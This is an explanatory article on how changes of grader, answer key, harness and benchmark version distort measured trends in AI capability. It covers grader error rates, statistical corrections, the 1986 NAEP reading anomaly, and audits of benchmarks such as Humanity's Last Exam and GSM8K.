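# How changes of grader, rubric and benchmark version affect measured trends in AI capability

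## How AI capability trends are built from benchmark scores

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what AI models can do. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. To build a capability trend, researchers plot the scores of many models against their release dates. The resulting line shows how fast AI is improving in an area such as mathematics or programming.

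A trend line built from benchmark scores takes years to accumulate, and few benchmarks stay the same for that long. Their maintainers correct errors in the answer key, drop broken questions, replace the grading software and change how the final score is calculated. An old model and a new one can then have scores from effectively different tests with the same name. How much this affects the trend depends on what changed and whether anyone re-evaluated the old models.

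### What goes into a score

GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, has the usual parts of a benchmark. Each question is an item, and the stored correct letters form the answer key. In a programming benchmark, the key is more often a set of hidden tests that the model's code must pass. The harness consists of the software that gives the model the test, the wording of the prompt, any tools the model may use, and the limits on time and length.

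The grader then determines whether an answer counts. For GPQA Diamond, the grader is a short program that looks for the chosen letter. For free-form answers, it may be a person or a second language model (a judge model), and either may use a rubric, the written criteria for awarding credit. Finally, a scoring formula, often a plain average, turns the marks into one number. The items, key, harness, grader and formula together make up the instrument. A version break is a point in a series of scores where the instrument changed.

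Even a very simple grader affects the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the science benchmark GPQA Diamond itself and gives no points for an answer that isn't in a prescribed format. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25% on average. Two older models, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, averaged 15%, and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. They scored below chance because they formatted their answers badly, and a more forgiving grader would presumably have given the same answers higher scores.

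### Why two scores with the same name may not compare

Writers at Epoch AI, in a newsletter article that gives their own views, described where two runs of the same benchmark can differ. They compared four public software packages for running GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different prompt. Default temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, ranged from 0 to 1. They then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. The prompt seems to matter little for a modern model on a short multiple-choice test.

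Evaluation settings have mattered more in the past. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got a mean of 55% over 16 runs, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. Developers' scores on this benchmark generally match independent runs, according to the newsletter, so a ten-point gap may be unusual, but it is large enough to be mistaken for the improvement from one model generation to the next.

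The differences grow when the model has to act as well as answer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold (the part of the harness that runs the model as an agent and supplies its tools) changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Scaffolds matter most for weaker models, which complicates trends because the weaker models are mostly the older ones. Some results also cover fewer tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems.

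The connection to the model is also part of the harness. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated customer, between its own API and the standard one. Scores for open models also depend on which of many companies hosts them. When the newsletter sent the same questions to the same models through different hosts, some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so all three effort levels scored alike. Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Such bugs tend to get fixed in the months after a release, so a score taken in the first week can understate a new model's capability.

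### From scores to a trend line

Several kinds of organisation build trends. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with the same documented settings for every model, and collects other results from official leaderboards and primary sources. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. Leaderboard operators add new models to a running table as they appear. Developers publish a new model's scores beside those of its predecessors in release reports, and may take the older scores from an earlier report instead of rerunning the benchmark.

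An analyst first chooses whether to include all models or only those that set a record when they came out. The simplest fit is a least-squares line, score = a + b × date, where b is the trend in points per year. Percentage scores cannot pass 100, so an S-shaped curve usually fits better over a longer period. Time horizons have no such ceiling and grow exponentially, so METR fits a line to their logarithm and calculates a doubling time from the slope.

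The fitting procedure cannot separate improvement in the models from a change that makes the test easier. Suppose four models are released a year apart and would score 20, 30, 40 and 50 on an unchanged benchmark, a slope of 10 points a year. If a revision between the second and third models adds 6 points to every later score, and the earlier scores are left as they were, the series becomes 20, 30, 46 and 56 and the fitted slope rises to 12.4. Nearly a fifth of the measured progress then comes from the revision, yet the four points still lie close to a straight line.

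### Separating the model from the instrument

The reported change between two models equals the change in capability plus the change in the instrument. Write S₁(A) for the score of old model A on version 1 of a benchmark, and S₂(B) for the score of new model B on version 2. Then

S₂(B) − S₁(A) = [S₂(B) − S₂(A)] + [S₂(A) − S₁(A)].

The first bracket compares the two models on the new version, and the second compares the old model's scores on the two versions. Both require S₂(A), the old model's score on the new version, which is often unavailable.

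There is also a second way to split the same total, through the new model's score on the old version:

S₂(B) − S₁(A) = [S₁(B) − S₁(A)] + [S₂(B) − S₁(B)].

The two ways of splitting a reported gain between capability and the benchmark revision agree only if the revision changes both models' scores equally. Say A scored 40 on version 1 and B scored 60 on version 2, a reported gain of 20 points. If A would score 48 on version 2, the capability gain is 12 points and the revision added 8. If B would have scored 57 on version 1, the capability gain is 17 points and the revision added 3. Both splits are correct, but they differ because the revision raised the older model's score more. The size of the gain therefore depends on which version is used to measure it, and a careful report of the trend has to name that version.

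Finding the missing number requires re-scoring, and the work involved depends on which part of the evaluation changed. If the items, prompt or tools are new, someone has to run the old model on the new version. Often the old model is unavailable, because developers withdraw old models and never give outsiders access to some others. For example, Epoch AI has no scores of its own for PaLM or Gopher, two Google models that stayed internal.

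When an answer key is corrected or a grader is replaced, it is usually enough to re-mark the answers the old model gave at the time. This works as long as the model's instructions would have been the same. If the new grader expects a format that the old prompt never asked for, the old model loses marks for not following an instruction it never received.

If only the formula changed, recomputing the score from the stored marks is enough. This also works for dropping faulty items from the average, provided someone kept the mark for each item and not just the overall percentage.

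Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the benchmarks it runs itself, showing every exchange with the model and how each answer was scored. It withholds the logs for MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because of copyright discussions. It publishes logs for only ten public questions from FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Outsiders need these logs to re-mark answers, so they can check the grading of GPQA Diamond but not of most of FrontierMath.

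### The 1986 reading anomaly

School testing ran into this problem decades earlier. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to see whether the country's schoolchildren are improving. Its reading trend began in 1971 and was disrupted by the 1986 results. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) described a substantial apparent fall between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds, and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds.

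NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, called the fall in reading scores "unbelievable" and argued that everyone would have noticed a real decline of that size. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) describes how the staff checked it. They asked test publishers and state officials whether scores on other reading tests had dropped, and none had. They examined the sampling, the statistics and the types of question, and considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, had affected the results. None of this explained the fall, and NAEP postponed its trend report.

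But the test had changed a good deal between 1984 and 1986. The 1984 assessment covered reading and writing. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) set out a plan for four subject areas and a single testing period in the spring, instead of three points in the school year. An outside panel led by Edward Haertel of Stanford found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. Because the gap between low and high scorers had widened, the panel suspected that these changes had hurt weaker readers most. It also suspected that the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that one of the panel's 15 members, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She thought the decline was real and pointed to the move away from phonics in the early grades.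 Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast.

Beaton and colleagues conceded that existing data could not settle the argument. NAEP had given the 1984 test only to 1984 pupils and the 1986 test only to 1986 pupils, and it could not fill the gaps later because those pupils had grown older. So in 1988 the staff gave both tests to a sample of that year's pupils. Because both tests were given to the same population, a difference between the two sets of results would have to come from the tests.

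*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) found that reading performance had slipped slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and had recovered by 1988, according to Rothman (1990) in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The large drops in the original results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. For the 13-year-olds, the analysis changed a slight rise into a slight fall, so the redesign seems to have lowered scores for some age groups and raised them for another. The researchers admitted that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its trend report.

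Later experiments confirm that an unchanged question can get harder because of what surrounds it. Rose, Nagy and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, analysed a test that gave 1,632 German vocational students mathematics, science and reading questions in varying orders. Both a question's position and the order of the subjects affected how well students answered it.

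The rule that came out of the affair is still in use: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Zwick and colleagues added a practical recommendation that new items should count towards a long-term trend only after two consecutive assessments have used them. *Context Effects*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, goes further and says that the items that measure change should appear in identical forms, with identical timing and conditions. *The NAEP Primer* (Beaton, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) recounts that NAEP eventually split into a main assessment, which is modernised over time, and a long-term one, which keeps the old methods.

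Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, points out that what pupils learn keeps shifting, so a test that never changes measures less and less of it. The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) lists the options when a test has to change: start a new trend line, run the old and new lines side by side for a few rounds, or continue the old line if the change is trivial. Ho prefers gradual change, with stronger bridge studies for larger revisions. A good bridge study gives both versions of the test at the later date, but the best gives both versions at both dates, which also shows whether the revision affects earlier and later test-takers differently.

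For a school test, the best design has to be planned before the first test date. AI researchers can sometimes apply it afterwards, because a stored model does not change and can be tested again later. A bridge model, which is a model scored under both versions, serves the same purpose as the 1988 pupils. With enough bridge models, an analyst can attempt linking, which means estimating what a score on one version corresponds to on the other.

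### Why AI benchmarks change so often

The NAEP rule is hard to keep in AI because models improve so quickly. Epoch AI started its own evaluations with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, partly because models had not yet saturated them. A benchmark is saturated when good models score so close to full marks that their scores no longer distinguish them. Models soon came close to saturating MATH Level 5, and Epoch AI added harder competition problems and then FrontierMath. A trend in mathematics that spans those years therefore has to switch from one set of problems to another.

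High scores also expose errors in the answer key. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's key is wrong, and a model's own mistakes never match the wrong answers in the key. When the model truly solves half the items, the key is to blame for fewer than 3 in 100 of its lost marks, and nobody notices. When it truly solves 97%, the key is to blame for about half of them. By then the model may know the subject better than the people who wrote the key, and anyone who reviews the answers marked wrong starts to find mistakes in the key. Corrections therefore tend to come late, after most of the older models have been scored.

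Benchmarks also change when a language model used to run them is replaced. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses a language model to mark the answers, and tau-bench uses one to play the customer. Epoch AI notes that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score. When the model's developer withdraws it, the benchmark's operators have to replace it, even if the questions and answer key are still sound. Other changes happen without a new version number. For example, agents that can search the web sometimes find the benchmark's answers there, so evaluators have to keep adding sites to a list of blocked domains, which slightly changes the harness from month to month.

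## How a change of grader changes a measured trend

A grader can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, t, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Both terms come from medical testing. A perfect grader has s = t = 1. An answer-matching program that accepts 80 of every 100 correct answers and 5 of every 100 wrong ones has s = 0.80 and t = 0.95.

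If these two numbers are the same for every model, they are enough to work out how a new grader will shift a trend.

### The score a grader reports

Say a model answers a share p of the items correctly. The grader accepts a share s of those answers, which adds sp to the score. The model gets the other 1 − p wrong, and the grader accepts a share 1 − t of those by mistake, which adds (1 − t)(1 − p). The observed score q is the sum:

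q = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p) = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)p.

The observed score therefore rises linearly with true accuracy, from 1 − t when every answer is wrong to s when every answer is right. With the program above, a model that gets every answer wrong would score 5% on average, and a perfect model would score 80%.

When one grader marks both an old model A and a new model B, the 1 − t cancels out of the difference:

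q(B) − q(A) = (s + t − 1)[p(B) − p(A)].

The grader multiplies every true difference between models by s + t − 1, known as Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares the grader to a linear filter because it keeps the models in the same order but reduces the gaps between them. At J = 0, all models get the same expected score.

The shrinking happens because the grader overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that wrong answers marked right and right answers marked wrong cancel out when a model's accuracy is (1 − t)/(2 − s − t). For the answer-matching program this is 20%. The program overrates models below that level and underrates models above it, so a trend that climbs past 20% looks flatter than it is.

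A grader that agrees with people more often can still have a smaller J. Collot and colleagues compare two judge models on a safety task where about 8% of the responses were violations. One judge was right 85% of the time and had a J of 0.61. The other was right 90% of the time, mostly because it was better at passing the many harmless responses, but its J was 0.49. The same could happen on a hard benchmark where nearly all answers are wrong. A maintainer who chose the replacement grader by its overall agreement with people could then measure a flatter trend.

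### The size of the version break

Suppose the old model's true accuracy is 40% and the new model's is 60%. The old grader is the program above, with J = 0.75. The new grader has s = 0.95 and t = 0.98, so J = 0.93.

| Grader | Old model (true 40%) | New model (true 60%) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader for both | 35.0% | 50.0% | 15.0 points |
| New grader for both | 39.2% | 57.8% | 18.6 points |
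| Each model keeps the grader of its day | 35.0% | 57.8% | 22.8 points |

The true gain is 20 points. Using either grader throughout understates it, and the mixed series overstates it, even though the new grader is better in both respects. The mixed figure is closer to the truth than the old grader's only because the shrinkage and the version break partly cancel. If the new model were no better than the old one, the mixed series would still show a gain of 4.2 points.

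The version break is the difference between the two graders' scores for the same answers. Writing s′ and t′ for the new grader, it is

V(p) = (s′ − s)p − (t′ − t)(1 − p),

which here works out to V(p) = 0.18p − 0.03. The new grader accepts more correct answers, which helps models in proportion to how many they have. It also catches more wrong answers, which costs the weakest models most. A model with nothing right loses 3 points, one at about 17% keeps the same score, and a perfect one gains 15. The break is 4.2 points for the old model and 7.8 for the new one, so the gain of 22.8 splits either into 18.6 + 4.2 or into 15 + 7.8.

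Adding a constant to every old score corrects them all only when s + t is the same for both graders. Suppose an analyst re-marks the 40% model, finds the 4.2-point break and adds 4.2 points to every score from the old grader. A model with a true accuracy of 10% would move from 12.5% to 16.7%, although the new grader would have given it 11.3%. A 60% model would move from 50% to 54.2%, but the new grader would have given it 57.8%. When s + t differs, the conversion from old scores to new ones is a line with a slope other than 1, and finding it takes at least two bridge models of different ability.

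### When the error rates depend on the model

Even this conversion assumes that a grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every model, and there is good evidence that this is often false.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based programs that compare a model's mathematical answer with the stored one. These programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject some correct answers written in a different form, such as 180 minutes for 3 hours. They accepted only 86% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of four problem sets. One program also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from two reasoning models than from weaker models, probably because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and harder for fixed rules to match. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to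 decide which answers were correct, after checking that it agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples.

Specificity can change much more. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The judges accepted more wrong solutions from strong models because these tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake, while those from weak models contained contradictions or visible slips. Sensitivity rose only slightly as the answering models improved.

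The pattern also holds for newer judge models. *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark that tests whether models can check advanced mathematics step by step, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in that of the other two. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 93% of its own correct steps and 85% of GPT-5's. Sensitivity can therefore depend on which company's model is answering as well as on that model's ability. An answer key should make a judge much harder to fool on short answers, so the large drop in specificity matters most for proofs, essays and other work that a judge must grade without one.

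When the error rates vary, the gain that a single grader measures has three parts:

q(B) − q(A) = [s(A) + t(A) − 1][p(B) − p(A)] + [s(B) − s(A)]p(B) + [t(A) − t(B)][1 − p(B)].

The first term is the shrunken true gain. The second is negative if the grader rejects a larger share of the new model's correct answers than of the old model's, and the third is positive if it accepts a larger share of the new model's wrong answers. With the old grader from the example, the measured gain was 15 points. If its sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for the new model, the measured gain would drop to 12. If instead its specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.85, the measured gain would rise to 19. Keeping the same grader for years therefore prevents a version break but does not guarantee comparable scores. The size of a version break can also depend on which model an analyst re-marks, even among models with the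 same true accuracy.

### Correcting scores with human-checked answers

Medical researchers have long had a way to undo a test's errors. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the adjustment. For a benchmark, people check a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. The share of correct answers that the grader accepted estimates s, and the share of wrong answers that it rejected estimates t. The analyst then solves the observed-score formula for p:

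p = (q + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

In the worked example, the old model's 35% becomes (0.35 − 0.05)/0.75 = 40%, and the new model's 57.8% becomes (0.578 − 0.02)/0.93 = 60%. The corrected gain equals the true gain of 20 points, even though different graders marked the two models. The method needs only the old score and the old grader's error rates, so in principle it also works for a model that nobody can run again.

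Lee and colleagues applied the correction to judge models. They used GPT-4.1-mini to predict which of two chatbot responses people had preferred, for six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous responses. They estimated GPT-4.1-mini's error rates from 10% of the votes and tested the correction on the rest. The raw win rates were noticeably off for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction when using GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the study used these figures to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. This assumes that the error rates are constant across all of those pairs, as the study acknowledged.

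Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, uses the human-checked answers more directly. It takes the grader's average score on a large set and subtracts the grader's average error on a small random sample from the same model:

p = q − average of (grader's mark − human mark).

If the new grader gives the new model 57.8% and marks the checked answers 2.2 points too low on average, the estimate is 60%. This calculation doesn't require estimating s or t. A refinement called PPI++ also weights the grader's marks by how useful they are. If they are useless, their weight falls to zero and the estimate is the score from the human marks alone.

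Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when the answers people check are chosen purely at random. Their simulations showed the same result. Many evaluations don't choose answers at random, though. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

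### How much uncertainty the correction adds

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by s + t − 1, so it magnifies any error in the observed score or in the estimated error rates. If n is the number of answers that only the grader marked, and people have also checked m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²t(1 − t)/m₀]/(s + t − 1)².

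The variance grows without limit as s + t − 1 approaches zero. The standard errors below assume a model with a true accuracy of 60%, 500 answers that only the grader marked, and 200 more that people also checked. They come from this formula and from Chen and colleagues' formula for the basic form of prediction-powered inference.

| s | t | s + t − 1 | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
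|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 4.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 9.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 20.6 points | 5.0 points |

The 200 human marks alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, and only the best grader in the table clearly improves on that. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven they tested was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. Their 95% confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 points wide on average, wider than many of the gains between model generations.

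The corrected estimate can be very imprecise if the grader's error rates were measured on too few correct answers or too few wrong ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example in which 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. The correction can also give an impossible result. If a grader is estimated to accept 5% of wrong answers and a model scores 3%, the corrected accuracy is below zero. Unless this is due to sampling noise, the estimated error rates are wrong for that model.

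Suppose people check 200 answers from each model in the worked example's mixed comparison. The standard error of the 20-point gain is then about 4.9 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction and about 4.1 with prediction-powered inference. Without correction, the typical error is roughly 4 points, which combines the 2.8-point bias with ordinary sampling error. At this sample size, correction is hardly worth the labour. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists had already found cases where the corrected estimate was further from the truth on average than the raw one. Correction is more worthwhile on larger benchmarks, because extra items reduce the sampling error but not the bias.

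### Borrowing error rates from another generation

Human marking is expensive, but prediction-powered inference needs newly human-checked answers from each model in a capability trend. Even if the grader's error rates never change, its average error depends on the share of answers that are correct, which changes from model to model. The old grader marks the 40% model 5 points too low and the 60% model 10 points too low, so an analyst who measured the error on the first model and applied it to the second would get 55% instead of 60%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the method became biased whenever the accuracy of the checked sample differed from that of the test set.

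The Rogan–Gladen correction tolerates a change in accuracy, but it needs s and t to stay the same. If the error rates come from model A and the score from model B, Fiedler's formula for the bias in B's corrected score becomes

{[s(B) − s(A)]p(B) − [t(B) − t(A)][1 − p(B)]}/[s(A) + t(A) − 1].

The numerator is the distortion already in the raw score, and dividing by J makes it larger. Zhou and colleagues measured specificities of 0.68 and 0.17 for Qwen2.5-72B. If these applied to an older and a newer model respectively, with a sensitivity of 0.95 for both and true accuracies of 40% and 60%, the raw scores would be about 57% and 90%, a gain of 33 points. Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates on the older model would give 40% and 92%. The older model's score would then be right, but the measured gain would be 52 points when the true gain is 20.

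Fiedler found a similar failure in real data, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, was given each model's reasoning without its final choice and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma was 4.8 points better on biology questions, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates from Qwen's answers put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Separate error rates for each model gave an estimate near zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate samples got the direction right, although its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true difference.

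The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so checking the judge on both models would have revealed the problem in advance. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. This requires human-checked answers from both models, which loses part of the saving from borrowing.

Even a comparison that passes the check can be wrong. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost level, and the difference in J was small enough to be chance. Yet correcting with borrowed error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ with separate samples put it 0.9 points behind. When measuring a trend, it is safer to check new answers from every generation. For a withdrawn model, this is possible only if someone kept its answers.

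## Corrected answer keys and re-annotated questions

Even a perfect grader gives wrong marks when the stored answer is wrong. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the larger model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The stored answer was a rate below 1, on the reasoning that different hardware operations round numbers differently, so models that answered exactly 1 were marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer to exactly 1, since identical models give every word the same probability.

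Other questions are ambiguous, so several answers are defensible but only one earns credit. Some give credit to almost any answer. Maintainers can repair or remove these questions, and the effect on a trend depends on which flaws they find and which models they rescore.

### Why flaws surface late

High scores expose flawed items, and a simple formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share f of the items are so badly flawed that no answer earns a mark, and a model solves a share p of the sound ones. It fails every flawed item and a share 1 − p of the rest. The part of its failures that comes from flawed items is

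f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)].

If 5% of a benchmark's items are flawed and a model is marked wrong on all of them, those items account for about 10% of its marked errors when it solves half the sound items, 51% when it solves 95% of them, and 84% when it solves 99%.

The same formula explains how a benchmark can have many flaws from the start. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed it. This filter removes questions the models can solve but keeps nearly every question with a wrong key. If 5% of submitted questions had wrong keys and the models could solve 80% of the sound ones, 21% of the questions that passed would have wrong keys. Experts also reviewed the questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last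 Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

### ImageNet, MMLU and GSM8K

Image recognition researchers ran into faulty answer keys years before language model researchers did. ImageNet, their main benchmark in the 2010s, had one correct label per picture, although many pictures show several objects. Lucas Beyer and colleagues had people relabel the test pictures for *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020) and allowed more than one correct label. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones. The newer models had apparently learned some habits of the original labelling, such as which of two objects the annotators tended to name. A faulty key can therefore exaggerate progress if newer models get better at matching its faults.

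The error rate in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, varied widely by subject. Aryo Gema and colleagues re-annotated 100 questions from each subject to make MMLU-Redux (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024). They estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained an error, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled. The corrections changed the ranking of models in several subjects. Such errors can badly distort the trend for a single subject, even though their effect is diluted in the overall MMLU average.

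Correcting GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, made the difference between two models look larger. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that leading models still failed some elementary problems and that label errors had hidden these failures. The same MIT group then revised the whole GSM8K test set to produce GSM8K-Platinum. They read every question on which at least one of several leading models disagreed with the key, removed the ambiguous ones and corrected a few answers in the key.

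Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (February 2025) each made 45 errors on the original GSM8K test. On GSM8K-Platinum, Llama made 17 errors and Claude made 2. The original test therefore showed no progress over those seven months, while errors on the corrected test fell by almost 90%. The difference in accuracy on GSM8K-Platinum is still little more than one percentage point, so it would be hard to see on an ordinary trend chart.

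### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse used human and AI review to check HLE's chemistry and biology questions, and reported that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. It also released a smaller set of vetted questions. Scale AI, which had built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, then had experts check similar questions and got 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. The rule for handling disagreement among experts therefore accounted for much of the gap between the two estimates.

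Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several AI models attempted it eight times. Internal experts then decided whether to keep the question unchanged. If a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 needed no change, 1,143 were repairable, and 689 remained uncertain.

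Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation, which is not scored. To measure the effect of the others, Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times on the text-only questions in both versions. The last column below covers only questions whose wording or answer they repaired.

| Model | Original HLE | Revised HLE | Change | Repaired questions, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | +7.8 | 48.9% |
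| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | +7.9 | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | +10.0 | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | +8.8 | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | +8.2 | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | +11.5 | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | +9.1 | 43.1% |

The models' ranking stayed the same, except that the revision broke a tie. The gains given in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to 0.7 points, so small differences between models mean little. Scores on the repaired questions alone rose by 30 to 40 points. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the repaired questions implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score.

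From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose by 9.0 points on the original HLE questions and 8.0 on the revised ones. An analyst who compared the older model's score on the original questions with the newer model's score on the revised ones would get a gain of 16.8 points, about twice the gain on either version alone.

Weaker models gained at least as much from the corrected keys as stronger ones, although correcting a key that rejects right answers should help strong models most, as a more sensitive grader does. The likely reason is that the repaired questions were easier than the rest. Gemini 3 Pro beat Grok 4.1 Fast by 19 points on the whole revised exam but by only 6 on the repaired questions. This fits how Phan and colleagues selected questions, since some easy ones must have passed the filter only because their keys were wrong.

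The repairs could also have favoured answers that most models give, because the reviewers used model answers as supporting evidence. However, human experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen model gained no more than the average. Zhai and colleagues also found a sign of faulty wording that does not depend on the answer key. After they repaired questions with faulty statements, every model's average stated confidence in its answers to those questions rose, by about 2 to 11 points.

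The revision is less complete in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that did not pass the first check, reviewers could not settle about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. In mathematics they could usually decide, and judged 37% of the answers wrong. A corrected trend is therefore more trustworthy for mathematics than for the humanities.

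Developers still report HLE scores without naming a version. OpenAI's September 2026 release report, *GPT-6 Astra*, labels its FrontierMath results "v2" but its HLE results only "with tools". Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest HLE score in the report, at 65.0%. If the estimate for text-only questions holds for the whole exam, a model that solved every sound question might score only 75 to 80% on the original key, so 65% would be closer to the maximum than it looks.

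Even when researchers know which questions are faulty, they often lack the data to correct old scores. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a table of HLE marks for 19 models on 1,792 questions, but only 39% of its cells are filled. These marks are also not enough to apply a corrected key, because a mark of "incorrect" does not show whether the model gave the answer that now counts as right.

### The revision of FrontierMath

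FrontierMath originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Of the private problems in Tiers 1–3, 57% had been solved by at least one model. Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts would raise this to no more than 70%. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach.

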